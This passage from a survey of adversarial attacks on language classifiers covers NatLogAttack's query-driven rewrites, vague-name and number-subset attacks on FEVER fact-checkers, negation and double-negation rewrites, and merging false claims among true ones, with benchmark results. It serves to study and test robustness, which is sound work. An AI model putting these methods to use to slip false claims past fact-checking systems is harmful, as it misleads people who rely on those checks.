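6. **Query the victim.** The program submits the candidates one at a time, the most fluent first, and stops as soon as the victim gives a wrong label.
7. **Repeat.** If every candidate fails, the program takes the one that left the victim least confident in the correct label and edits it again. It gives up after 500 attempts.

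The last step uses the victim's confidence scores, so an attacker who sees only the labels could not run the program as designed.

The running example shows why the third step matters. The premise is "Reign Over Me is a 2007 American drama film", the hypothesis is "Reign Over Me is not a 2010 film", and the label is entailment. The program has to weaken the hypothesis while keeping this label. The standard list of relations begins with equivalence, forward entailment and reverse entailment. For "film", which stands under "not", the parser returns equivalence, reverse entailment and forward entailment. Weakening the hypothesis requires forward entailment, which is third in the parser's list. The third relation in the standard list is reverse entailment, so the replacement must be more specific than "film".

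WordNet could supply "documentary" as a replacement for "film", and an inserted adjective could turn "film" into "French film". This gives two candidates, "Reign Over Me is not a 2010 documentary" and "Reign Over Me is not a 2010 French film". Both are still entailed, since a film made in 2007 is not a 2010 film of any kind. Suppose the victim labels both correctly, with 90% confidence for the first and 70% for the second. The program would start again from the second candidate and might try "Reign Over Me is not a 2010 French film with subtitles". If the victim labels this sentence "neutral" or "contradiction", the attack has succeeded.

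A program that missed the "not" in "Reign Over Me is not a 2010 film" would treat the context as upward and might delete "2010" to weaken the claim. The result, "Reign Over Me is not a film", is false, so the victim classifier would be correct to change its answer.

Parsers sometimes mislabel contexts. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) tests a different rule-based program for the same job. The program's labels matched the context labels in the dataset of Yanaka and colleagues on 88.3% of items. Its developers had already revised the rules twice against that dataset, so accuracy on new text is probably lower. Many of the errors occurred near the word "only", where the program marked upward contexts as neither upward nor downward.

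### Results against BERT and RoBERTa

Zheng and Zhu tested NatLogAttack in 2023 on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained for NLI. They compared it with five earlier attacks: PWWS, TextFooler, PSO, BertAttack and Clare. These attacks select edits based on similarity of meaning or the predictions of a language model, and none checks whether a context is upward or downward. The table gives the human-validated success rates for attacks meant to keep the label, on the dataset that separates upward from downward contexts.

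| Context | Victim | NatLogAttack | Best rival | NatLogAttack queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | BERT | 57.9% | 47.8% (TextFooler) | 30.1 |
| Upward | RoBERTa | 59.7% | 47.2% (BertAttack) | 27.5 |
| Downward | BERT | 56.0% | 48.3% (PWWS) | 55.4 |
| Downward | RoBERTa | 52.3% | 47.4% (BertAttack) | 40.2 |

On three other NLI datasets, NatLogAttack's rate was between 35.7% and 49.3%. All these figures cover synonyms and double negations as well as changes of scope, so they don't measure how well broadening or narrowing works alone.

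The rivals did worse partly because their edits broke the logical relation between premise and hypothesis. In one example, the premise was "The purple alien did not throw balls" and the hypothesis was the same sentence with "tennis balls". Clare changed "balls" to "soccer balls" in the premise and "tennis balls" to "balls" in the hypothesis. An alien that threw no soccer balls may still have thrown tennis balls, so the new hypothesis no longer follows. *Analyzing Robustness of Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools against Adversarial Rephrasing Attacks* (Layne, Ratul and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that existing attack programs often changed the meaning of scientific claims entirely.

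NatLogAttack needed more queries in downward contexts. Zheng and Zhu attribute this to insertions, since weakening a claim in these contexts usually requires adding words, and insertions fail more often than deletions. Their examples suggest that the rewrites can also sound unnatural. One successful rewrite, "I can't speak German confidently at all on trampoline", is logically safe, but hardly anybody would write it.

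The program can also aim to change the correct label. For instance, where the premise mentioned only a nice big hat, it changed the hypothesis "She's wearing a nice hat" to "She's wearing a nice straw hat". The narrower hypothesis is neutral, but RoBERTa still labelled it an entailment. The next table compares RoBERTa's results on this kind of narrowing with its results on attacks that keep the label.

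| Dataset | Label kept: success | Label kept: queries | Entailment to neutral: success | Entailment to neutral: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5% | 45.0 | 56.8% | 2.6 |
| MED | 55.5% | 33.9 | 52.1% | 3.0 |
| MNLI | 39.7% | 46.1 | 50.7% | 4.8 |
| SICK | 49.3% | 42.9 | 57.4% | 4.4 |

(MED is the dataset by Yanaka and colleagues, and SICK is a set of sentence pairs with everyday descriptions.)

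Zheng and Zhu conclude from the low query counts that the victim models are more vulnerable to label-changing attacks. They think the models have memorised superficial features that go with the original label, and perform poorly when the logic changes but most of the words stay the same. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

One reason is that the two kinds of attack succeed under different conditions. An attack that keeps the correct label has to make the victim change its answer, which may take dozens of edits. An attack that changes the correct label succeeds if the victim repeats its answer, as most classifiers will often do after a one-word edit. We would therefore expect a low query count for any model that reacts weakly to small changes, whatever the cause. Testing the explanation would require comparing how often the victim changes its answer after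 edits of equal size that do and don't change the correct label.

The query counts also leave out failed attacks, and the success rates are less one-sided than the counts. Attacks from contradiction to entailment, which rely on negation, succeeded in 33.4% to 37.7% of cases. In all six comparisons, they succeeded less often than attacks that kept the label. An attack can fail because the victim model classified the example correctly or because the annotators rejected the planned label, and the combined rate doesn't distinguish the two.

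Some planned labels were doubtful. For the premise "Many aliens drank some coke", the program changed the hypothesis "Many aliens drank some soda" to "Many aliens drank some alcohol", with "contradiction" as the planned label. Soda and alcohol are mutually exclusive categories, but aliens who drank some of one could also have drunk some of the other, so strictly the label should be "neutral". RoBERTa predicted "entailment", which is wrong under either label.

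### Datasets that test upward and downward contexts

NatLogAttack searches for any rewrite that a given victim model misclassifies. Fixed test sets are better for showing which contexts a model handles incorrectly, because they test every model on the same items.

The clearest result comes from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis replaces one noun in the premise with a broader or narrower one. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun is in the scope of "not", which reverses the direction of entailment. A BERT model trained on SNLI labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" correctly, but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. Half of the pairs were entailment and half were neutral, so guessing between those labels would have scored 50%. The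 score near zero means that the model judged the nouns correctly but ignored the reversal. For example, given that three children are not holding flowers, it would wrongly conclude that they are not holding plants.

Geiger and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences. Further training on a modest number of MoNLI pairs with "not" removed most of the weakness. The model then reached 90.0% accuracy on such pairs, although the test used nouns that it had not seen under negation in training. Its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%.

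Yanaka and colleagues covered a much wider range of words and structures. Their Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) has 5,382 pairs, some written by crowd workers and others taken from linguistics publications. BERT trained on MNLI scored 82.7% in upward contexts and 22.8% in downward ones, where always giving the more frequent answer would have scored 63.3%. The researchers found only 77 downward inferences among MNLI's approximately 392,000 training pairs.

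To fill this gap, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (*HELP*, 2019) automatically generated about 36,000 training pairs, more than 21,000 of them downward. Adding these pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on MED to 70.3% in downward contexts but lowered it to 76.0% in upward ones. Its accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.6% to 84.4%. Of 500 generated pairs that the researchers checked by hand, 146 sounded unnatural.

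The gain didn't extend to every structure. Some MED items place a phrase under two downward words, which makes the context upward again. BERT's accuracy on these items fell from 74.2% to 28.7% after the extra training. The model had probably learned to reverse its answer whenever a downward word appeared, regardless of how many there were. Before the extra training, it could have got these items right by treating every context as upward.

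The tested models also struggled with "few", which appears in 148 of the 394 problems that all of them got wrong. When Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", which changes the context from downward-entailing to upward-entailing, BERT's answers did not change.

Inferences that remove or add words also remained difficult for the models. In the experiments with HELP, all the models failed on 68 problems from two older test sets. In 44 of these, every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise but the inference was invalid, as in the step from "He is either in London or in Paris" to "He is in London". In 13 others, the hypothesis added words and the inference was valid. Yanaka and colleagues note that HELP already contains about 21,000 problems of these types, so more of the same data may not help.

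All of these models are small and date from 2020 or earlier. People also often disagree with the test sets' computed labels, a problem that newer models would not remove. To build MED, Yanaka and colleagues used the rules of natural logic to label 15,339 pairs, then asked three crowd workers about each pair. All three agreed with the rules on only 3,354 pairs, or 22%, and only these became candidates for the test set. Workers could also mark a pair as unnatural, so not every mismatch was a logical error. A rewrite whose label depends on a downward context may be correct by the rules and still look wrong to most readers.

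### Vague names and number subsets in fact-checking

Changing the scope of a claim can also stop a fact-checking system from finding the evidence. Liu and colleagues describe EntityLess, a 2019 attack that replaces a name with a general term, for example "Harvard University" with "university". The name is the most useful search term in many claims, so the system retrieves the wrong pages or none at all.

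EntityLess usually makes a claim weaker. "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2007" could become "An American film was made in 2007", which is still true. But the false claim that it was made in 2010 would become "An American film was made in 2010", which is also true, so the attacker has avoided detection by giving up the falsehood. If the rewrite uses "the film" instead of "an American film", it may keep the false claim for readers who know from the context which film is meant. A classifier or annotator given only the sentence can't identify the film.

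FEVER's stricter score also requires the annotators' evidence. Another film from 2007 would support the vague claim just as well, so a system that answers correctly and cites that film could still lose points.

SubsetNum has produced some of the highest error rates. Liu and colleagues group it with attacks that make claims ambiguous, leave details unspecified or require several steps of reasoning. Citing *DeSePtion* (2020), they report that the tested systems gave wrong verdicts on more than 80% of SubsetNum claims on average. They also report that the systems in the second FEVER competition found none of the evidence required for these claims. A verdict reached without the evidence can't show whether a system understood the claim, so the 80% figure is weak support for the idea that classifiers fail at the logic of subsets. An experiment that supplied the correct evidence would separate reasoning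 errors from retrieval errors.

### Tests of newer language models

Recent studies of quantifiers mostly examine language models outside fact-checking. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that models processing both images and text use quantifiers differently than people do.

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, studied sentences with two quantifiers. In linguistics, "scope" refers to which quantifier takes priority, not how much a claim covers. "Every child climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed some tree or that they all climbed the same one. The second reading is stronger, and evidence that three children climbed three different trees would support the first reading but refute the second. The researchers tested seven models with at most 7 billion parameters each. For this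 sentence type, most models preferred the same reading as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading with a single child, while most of the models leaned towards different children. A writer can exploit such a sentence without editing it if readers and the classifier interpret it differently.

Freedman and Toni (2025) test broadening and narrowing most directly, in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They collected 517 claims of uncertain truth, such as one about the average IQ of left-handed people. They used GPT-4o to write a more specific and a more general version of each claim, and checked these versions by hand. They then asked seven models how likely each version was to be true, and counted how often the models rated the narrower claim as less likely than the original and the broader one as more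 likely.

In a test on 100 claims, GPT-4o rated the narrowed version less likely than the original in 66% of pairs and the broadened version more likely in 74%. When Freedman and Toni calculated its ratings from the probabilities of its possible answers, the figures rose to 76% and 83%. Smaller models generally scored lower, and nearly all of them did worse on narrowing than on broadening.

The failures include cases where the model rated both claims equally as well as cases where it rated the wrong claim higher. The models also received no evidence, and a model that rates two claims inconsistently from memory may still label both correctly when given a relevant sentence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may do better.

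Even so, the weaker result for narrowing matters because adding detail is the safer edit for someone spreading a false claim. Adding detail did not lower GPT-4o's rating in about a third of the pairs.

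## Adding a negation and adding two

Broadening or narrowing a claim often doesn't change its correct label, but negating the whole of a Supported or Refuted claim always reverses the label, and a second such negation restores it. Some negative words in English cover only part of a claim, and some pairs of negatives don't cancel, so a classifier can't determine the label by counting the word "not".

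### Four kinds of edit and their labels

The example claim is "The team won the match", in a sport that allows draws, except in the "not all" row, which starts from "All the players scored". As before, "open" means that somebody has to compare the rewrite with the evidence.

| Edit | Rewrite | The rewrite is | Supported becomes | Refuted becomes | Not Enough Information becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
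| Single negation | The team did not win the match | The negation | Refuted | Supported | Not Enough Information |
| Double negation | It is not true that the team did not win the match | Equivalent | Supported | Refuted | Not Enough Information |
| Negated antonym | The team did not lose the match | Weaker | Supported | Open | Supported or Not Enough Information |
| Partial negation: "barely" | The team barely won the match | Stronger | Open | Refuted | Refuted or Not Enough Information |
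| Partial negation: "not all" | Not all the players scored | The negation | Refuted | Supported | Not Enough Information |

"Did not lose" means "won or drew" for a team that played. If the evidence reports a draw, "won" is Refuted and "did not lose" is Supported. Tennis has no draws, so the two claims are equivalent there. Whether swapping one for the other can change the label therefore depends on whether the sport allows draws, which a dictionary of opposites doesn't record. Zheng and Zhu allow for this in NatLogAttack, which treats the antonym of a noun, verb or adjective as an alternation (both claims can be false), not as a negation.

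"Barely won" means that a team won, even though "barely" sounds negative, while "almost won" means that it did not. "Not all the players scored" is the exact negation of "all the players scored", although many readers also take it to mean that some did. Moving "not" later makes the sentence ambiguous, because "all the players did not score" can mean that nobody scored or that at least one player failed to. If half of them scored, the claim is Refuted on the first reading and Supported on the second.

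Adding even one negation can change more than the tester intends. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a test set by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions. A language model checked the results and rejected 17% of them, mostly because the negation did not cover exactly the original content. "Never" accounted for 84% of these scope failures, because it adds a claim about time. For example, a former mayor is not the mayor now, but it is false to say she was never the mayor.

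The last column of the table relies on a strict reading of "not". The evidence sentence for *Reign Over Me* doesn't mention awards, so "Reign Over Me did not win an Oscar" is Not Enough Information. Someone reading a complete list of winners would take the film's absence to mean it didn't win, and call the claim Supported. *Not What You Meant* (2026), a study of how language models reason from absent information, notes that the intended meaning of "not" varies between settings in this way. Testers have to tell the classifier which meaning applies, or they may count a reasonable answer as an error.

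(Toxicity filters raise a separate problem, because "He is not an idiot" still contains the insult.)

### When two negatives do not cancel

Rewriting "The critics were happy" as "The critics were not unhappy" adds two negatives and weakens the claim, because the new sentence is also true if the critics were indifferent. The labels are therefore the same as for "did not lose". Many speakers also use "not unhappy" as an understatement for "quite pleased", which makes annotators more likely to disagree about its label. "Not impossible", however, does mean "possible", because nothing lies between the two.

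When one of the negatives is a word such as "nobody", their order changes the meaning. "It is not true that nobody is working" means that somebody is working, while "Nobody is not working" means that everybody is.

In many dialects of English, a second negative reinforces the first. "The team didn't win nothing" means in these dialects that the team won nothing, but in standard English it means that the team won something. The two readings have opposite labels, so a classifier that cancels every pair of negatives would misclassify many social-media posts.

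Models seem to have more trouble with negative prefixes than with separate negative words. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports results on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answered 60.5% correctly when the negation was a single word such as "not" and 56.4% when it was a prefix or suffix, as in "unable" or "careless". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found very different accuracy for prefixes and "not" in negations it treats as equivalent. Some of these pairs differ in meaning, though. For example, an event with an even chance is not likely, but few people would call it unlikely.

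### Rewriting FEVER claims by rule

In 2019, Thorne and Vlachos measured how negation affects complete fact-checking systems. Their rules rewrite claims that contain common word pairs, such as "directed by", "was born" and "an American". Each rule has a pattern that picks out the parts of a claim and a template that puts them into a new sentence. One rule turns "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X".

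The rules fall into three classes. The examples below rewrite the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. (He produced it, and Peter Yates directed it.)

| Class | Number of rules | Example | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewrite | 23 | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt. | Refuted |
| Simple negation | 19 | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | Supported |
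| Complex negation | 23 | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | Supported |

Some simple negations also add a word such as "certainly" or "definitely". A complex negation combines a negation with a rearrangement of the sentence. It is not a double negation, and none of the three classes was designed to test two negations that cancel each other.

The rules matched 2,708 claims in FEVER's development set and produced 29,495 new ones, which kept the original evidence. Thorne and Vlachos tested four leading systems from the 2018 competition (UNC, UCL, Athene and Papelo) on the new claims, along with two baselines that combined a simple keyword search with one of two NLI models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM. In a separate test, they gave these two models the correct evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct labels before and after the rewriting.

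| System | Equivalent rewrites | Simple negations | Complex negations | All, with labels balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention, correct evidence given | 88.7 → 76.8 | 89.0 → 57.0 | 88.5 → 48.9 | 87.9 → 68.1 |
| ESIM, correct evidence given | 88.3 → 72.1 | 88.7 → 57.9 | 86.5 → 53.9 | 86.9 → 66.9 |
| Keyword search and Decomposable Attention | 52.4 → 43.9 | 68.2 → 53.6 | 67.0 → 47.7 | 50.5 → 39.2 |
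| Keyword search and ESIM | 52.5 → 43.5 | 61.3 → 48.7 | 59.6 → 47.8 | 51.3 → 39.9 |
| UNC | 71.9 → 51.2 | 75.5 → 53.7 | 75.2 → 44.5 | 71.2 → 49.2 |
| UCL | 78.2 → 56.8 | 82.2 → 56.6 | 82.4 → 50.0 | 77.0 → 53.8 |
| Athene | 68.6 → 40.3 | 71.5 → 57.0 | 71.2 → 53.0 | 68.0 → 38.8 |
| Papelo | 74.0 → 58.6 | 68.5 → 42.9 | 69.3 → 30.0 | 74.8 → 55.7 |

Athene had the largest overall loss, at 29 points. That figure is a poor measure of the harm from negation, because Athene lost most on the equivalent rewrites (28 points) and only 15 and 18 on the negations. Thorne and Vlachos found that it labelled most of the rewritten claims Supported.

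Papelo lost 39 points on complex negations, but it also had trouble finding evidence before giving a verdict. It chose evidence sentences with an entailment classifier, and the share of the required evidence that it found fell from 69% to 48% across all the rewrites. It then answered Not Enough Information to most of the new claims, which is always wrong for a negated claim in this test because Thorne and Vlachos applied the negating rules only to Supported and Refuted claims.

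The two rows with correct evidence best show how the models handled negation itself. Equivalent rewrites lowered these models' accuracy by 12 and 16 points, while negations lowered it by between 31 and 40. Accuracy after negation was still between 49% and 58%, so the models were not simply ignoring the negations. A model that ignored them would repeat its old answer and be wrong whenever that answer had been right, so its accuracy would fall from 89% to 11% or less.

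Some of the errors may come from the rules, because templates other than "was never born" can also produce wrong labels. One turns "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" into roughly "Reign Over Me is a film made in 2010 that originated from outside the United States". The new claim is wrong about the year and the country, but the rule labels it Supported. Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 claims by hand and rejected 30, all for being ungrammatical or nonsensical (21 used "it" for a person). They don't list wrong labels among the reasons.

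They also prepared a sample entry of 1,000 rewritten claims for the second FEVER competition. The six systems had an average error rate of 62.6% on these claims, compared with 45.5% on unmodified claims, when an answer counted as correct only if it came with the right evidence. About 60% of the sample consisted of equivalent rewrites, so this result, too, reflects the effect of unfamiliar sentence patterns more than the effect of negation.

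### Learning the word and not its effect

The leading explanation for negation errors is a bias in the training data. People asked to write a false claim often add "not" to a true one, as FEVER's annotators did. Negation words then occur mostly in Refuted claims, so a classifier can raise its training accuracy by treating them as a sign of that label.

The best-known result comes from classifiers that see only the claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster and colleagues (2019) found strong cues in FEVER claims, including negative phrases such as "did not", that predict the label without any evidence. When they built a test set in which these cues no longer helped, the accuracy of FEVER-trained models fell sharply, which shows that even models that read the evidence rely on such cues. Two 2018 studies cited in *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues,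 2026) found the same weakness in NLI datasets.

The source text probably makes the imbalance worse. Tan and Blanco cite an estimate that about 9% of Wikipedia sentences contain a negation, compared with over 28% of sentences in books. FEVER's annotators started from Wikipedia sentences, so few of their true claims would have contained a negation.

A toy classifier illustrates the problem. It starts from even odds of Refuted against Supported. Suppose "not" occurs in 30 of every 100 Refuted training claims and 3 of every 100 Supported ones, so the classifier multiplies the odds by 10 for each "not". It also checks the year, dividing the odds by 5 if the year matches the evidence and multiplying them by 5 if it doesn't. It answers Refuted if the result is above 1. The last column gives the answers of a second faulty classifier, which checks the year correctly but ignores negation.

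| Claim about *Reign Over Me* | Correct label | Odds of Refuted | Word-count answer | Answer if negation is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2007 | Supported | 0.2 | Supported | Supported |
| Not made in 2007 | Refuted | 2 | Refuted | Supported (wrong) |
| Not true that it was not made in 2007 | Supported | 20 | Refuted (wrong) | Supported |
| Made in 2010 | Refuted | 5 | Refuted | Refuted |
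| Not made in 2010 | Supported | 50 | Refuted (wrong) | Refuted (wrong) |
| Not true that it was not made in 2010 | Refuted | 500 | Refuted | Refuted |

The word-count classifier correctly labels the singly negated 2007 claim Refuted, with about 67% confidence. Adding a second "not" raises its confidence in Refuted to 95%, although that label is now wrong.

Different weights wouldn't fix this. Let m be 1 if the year matches and −1 if it doesn't, let n be the number of negations, and suppose that the classifier answers Supported when am + bn + c is above zero. To label "made in 2007" and "not made in 2010" as Supported, it needs

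a + c > 0 and −a + b + c > 0, which add up to b + 2c > 0.

To label "made in 2010" and "not made in 2007" as Refuted, it needs

−a + c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to b + 2c < 0.

No weights satisfy both conditions. The correct answer depends on the product m × (−1)ⁿ, so a negation has to reverse the effect of the year, which a fixed bonus for Refuted cannot do. Neural networks can learn such a reversal, but training does little to push them toward it if the data contains few negated false claims, because the shortcut classifies all the other claims correctly.

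Both faulty classifiers get four of the six claims right, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ on the doubly negated claims, where the word-count classifier mislabels the true one and the classifier that ignores negation labels both correctly, by luck. They also differ on singly negated true claims, but there the word-count classifier does better.

Thorne and Vlachos don't break down their results in this way. The models given correct evidence scored near 50% on negated claims. A habit of answering Refuted would produce that score if the two labels were about equally common, but so would guessing. The training-data account explains only a habit of answering Refuted, so it doesn't fit Athene's habit of answering Supported or Papelo's of answering Not Enough Information. Thorne and Vlachos suggest another cause, a reliance on shared words. A claim and its negation share nearly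 all their words with the evidence, so a model that mostly measures overlap would tend to give both the same label. The BERT model that Geiger and colleagues tested also seemed to disregard "not" when it compared broader and narrower nouns.

### How NatLogAttack inserts negations

NatLogAttack inserts a negation to change the correct label and generates a double negation to keep it. It takes the single negation from a list of words and phrases, including openings such as "It is not true that".

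Its best-known negation example starts from a sentence that is already negative. The premise describes two men in orange uniforms working in front of a train, and the hypothesis "Nobody is working" contradicts it. The program changed the hypothesis to "It is not true that nobody is working", a single edit that leaves two negations in the sentence. The premise entails this new hypothesis, but RoBERTa still predicted "contradiction". The result fits both faulty classifiers from the toy example, since one would count two negative expressions and the other would ignore the new phrase and repeat its earlier label.

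Another of Zheng and Zhu's examples is more informative. The premise is "He lied, without hesitation", and the program changed the hypothesis from "He lied, without any hesitation" to "He did not lie, without any hesitation". RoBERTa still predicted "entailment". A model that had learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction would probably have changed its prediction, so here RoBERTa seems to have given the negation too little weight. One example can't show whether models more often give negation too little weight or too much.

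When the program succeeded in turning a contradiction into an entailment, it needed 1.0 to 1.8 queries on average, depending on the dataset and the victim model. The first negated sentence was usually enough. Zheng and Zhu report no separate success rate for double negation.

### Benchmarks for negation in inference

Hossain and colleagues (2020) found in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* that standard NLI test sets contain few negations and that a model can often ignore them and still answer correctly. They wrote new pairs in which the negation matters, and the leading models of the time struggled with them.

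*ScoNe* (2023) tests whether models can identify which part of a sentence a negation applies to. Its items come in sets of six. Each item has up to two negations, and none, one or both of them affect the correct label, so a model can't succeed by counting negative words. InstructGPT models, OpenAI's early instruction-following models, did very badly on the inference items. They succeeded on a version written as short narratives, so the failure depended partly on the form of the task.

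Tan and Blanco ran newer tests on *ScoNe* and on the negated part of Geiger and colleagues' noun-replacement set. They trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI and gave the Llama models instructions without any training examples.

| Model | *ScoNe*: correct | Negated noun replacements: correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 62.8% | 6.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.4% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.2% | 43.5% |
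| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.4% | 48.5% |

The 6.0% scores repeat the near-zero result that Geiger and colleagues obtained with a smaller BERT in 2020, so a larger model of the same type didn't help. Llama's much higher scores on the noun replacements are close to what guessing between two labels would produce. As in the 2020 experiment, training on matching examples removed most of the weakness, and BERT-large and RoBERTa-large then scored above 99% on several of these test sets. The *ScoNe* scores are totals, so they don't show how well a model handles two negations that cancel.

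### Recent language models

The largest test of recent models used single negations. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among pairs where the model answered the plain question correctly, they counted how often the negation changed its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The six open-source models ranged from 28.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 62.6% (Gemma 3 27B). In most of the other cases, the model repeated its answer to the plain question, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain.

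The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside several open-source models and found that a negation weakens retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a few stock alternatives, such as Paris for capitals. If the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to remove it. In this respect, the models are more like the classifier that ignores negation than the one that counts negative words.

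These rates probably overstate how often the same models would mislabel a negated claim. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a person who wasn't expecting it might assume it was a mistake and answer "Madrid". "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is an ordinary sentence, and a fact-checker only has to label it, not come up with another answer.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in six open-weight models, using sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". The models gave the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one for 92% to 97% of sentences without a negation, but for only 45% to 58% of those with one. Guessing would score 50%. Even so, the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to components in the later layers that promote words often found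 together, a tendency they trace to the models' first stage of training. When they restricted these components, Mistral 7B's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 45.2% to 65.9%. The training data is again the suspected cause, though here it leads the model to associate topics rather than to link "not" with a label.

Stronger models have done better in some tests of reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with over 90% overall accuracy generally handled negation well. GPT-4o models were exceptions, scoring at or below chance on three of the patterns that involve negation.

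Evidence on double negation is more limited. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests whether models recognize that a double negation, unlike a single one, can introduce something for a later pronoun to refer to. "It is not true that there is no dog. It is barking" makes sense, while "There is no dog. It is barking" does not. Three of the tested models had trouble preferring the doubly negated version. Adding "in fact" helped most of them, but it also made every model prefer the single negation to a plain statement that the thing exists, so the models were reacting partly to familiar phrases.

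The 2026 benchmark on probability operators cites one comparison of simpler and more complex negation, Elkins and Chun's (2026) audit of ethical decisions. Open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. A compound negation isn't necessarily two negations that cancel out, so this result doesn't give an error rate for double negation.

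It is still unsettled whether step-by-step reasoning removes the error. A model that writes out its reasoning could first reduce "It is not true that the film was not made in 2007" to "The film was made in 2007" and then compare that with the evidence, which should help if the reduction is correct. However, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that even the best models seem to struggle with elementary ideas about negation in formal proofs. It quotes one explanation that a double negation can't be removed because the formula has three negations. This is wrong because the rule can remove the outer two and leave the third.

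The experiments on recent models use questions, sentence completions and proofs, and none involves labelling claims against evidence. A direct test would run the same model on plain, singly negated and doubly negated versions of each claim, with and without written reasoning, and report the results separately for claims that were originally true and those that were originally false. Ou and colleagues already use double negation against fact-checkers built on language models, so the results would have practical value.

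## Merging several claims into one

A writer can leave a false claim unchanged and add other claims next to it. The classifier still has to give the whole text one label, even if some parts are true, some are false and some are impossible to check.

### Ways to merge claims

The examples below use the film *Bullitt* again. Thorne and Vlachos quote evidence describing it as a 1968 American thriller directed by Peter Yates and produced by Phillip D'Antoni.

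| Way of merging | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | Peter Yates directed Bullitt and Phillip D'Antoni produced it | Supported |
| "Or" | Peter Yates or Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt | Supported |
| "Because" | Peter Yates directed Bullitt because Phillip D'Antoni produced it | Not Enough Information |
| Relative clause | Bullitt, which Phillip D'Antoni directed, came out in 1968 | Refuted |
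| A false claim among true ones | Bullitt is a 1968 American thriller that Phillip D'Antoni produced and directed | Refuted |

"A because B" is stronger than "A and B", because it also claims that B caused A. If the evidence supports both A and B but doesn't mention a cause, the label is Not Enough Information.

A relative clause between commas usually adds a claim in the same way as "and", but the two can differ under negation. In "It is not true that Bullitt, which Phillip D'Antoni directed, came out in 1970", the negation seems to apply only to the date, so most readers would think the writer is claiming that D'Antoni directed the film. He did not, so on that reading the sentence is Refuted. A classifier that applies the negation to everything after "not true" would label it Supported.

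A relative clause without commas narrows the noun before it. *DeSePtion*, a 2020 study by Hidey and colleagues, includes the test claim that *Home for the Holidays* stars an actress born in Georgia. A checker can't split this into "the film stars an actress" and "an actress was born in Georgia", because both could be true even if the actress born in Georgia isn't in the film. Finding one actress in the cast who was born elsewhere doesn't refute the claim.

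People often hide a false claim among true ones when they lie. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars built their statements partly from events they had experienced. It treats deception as a continuum from statements with no lies to statements that are entirely made up, whereas a classifier with three labels has to put each statement into one of three categories.

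### The correct label for a merged claim

The table gives the correct label for two claims joined by "and" or "or". The order of the claims doesn't matter.

| One claim | Other claim | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Supported | Refuted | Refuted | Supported |
| Supported | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information | Supported |
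| Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Refuted | Not Enough Information | Refuted | Not Enough Information |
| Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information or Refuted | Not Enough Information or Supported |

Every row except the last determines the merged claim's label. Evidence that leaves two claims undecided can still refute the merged claim, even if the two don't contradict each other. Suppose the evidence is that a film won exactly one Oscar. "It won Best Picture" and "it won Best Director" are each Not Enough Information, but the evidence refutes "it won Best Picture and Best Director".

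Hidey and colleagues use a simpler rule, which labels a merged claim Supported if both parts are Supported, Refuted if at least one part is Refuted, and Not Enough Information otherwise. It differs from the table only when both parts are undecided, where it always gives Not Enough Information. This could be wrong for FEVER claims, because the annotators often wrote several altered versions of the same fact, and two undecided versions may contradict each other, which would make the merged claim false.

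Human fact-checkers often don't follow the table. The American fact-checker PolitiFact rates statements "Half True" if they are partly accurate but leave out important details or context. A statement that is half true and half false might get this rating, but its label in the table is Refuted. Liu and colleagues note that some automated systems also use finer labels for degrees of truthfulness. On such a scale, adding true claims to a false one may correctly raise its rating, so a tester would need a new human rating for every merged claim.

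### Why merging misleads a classifier

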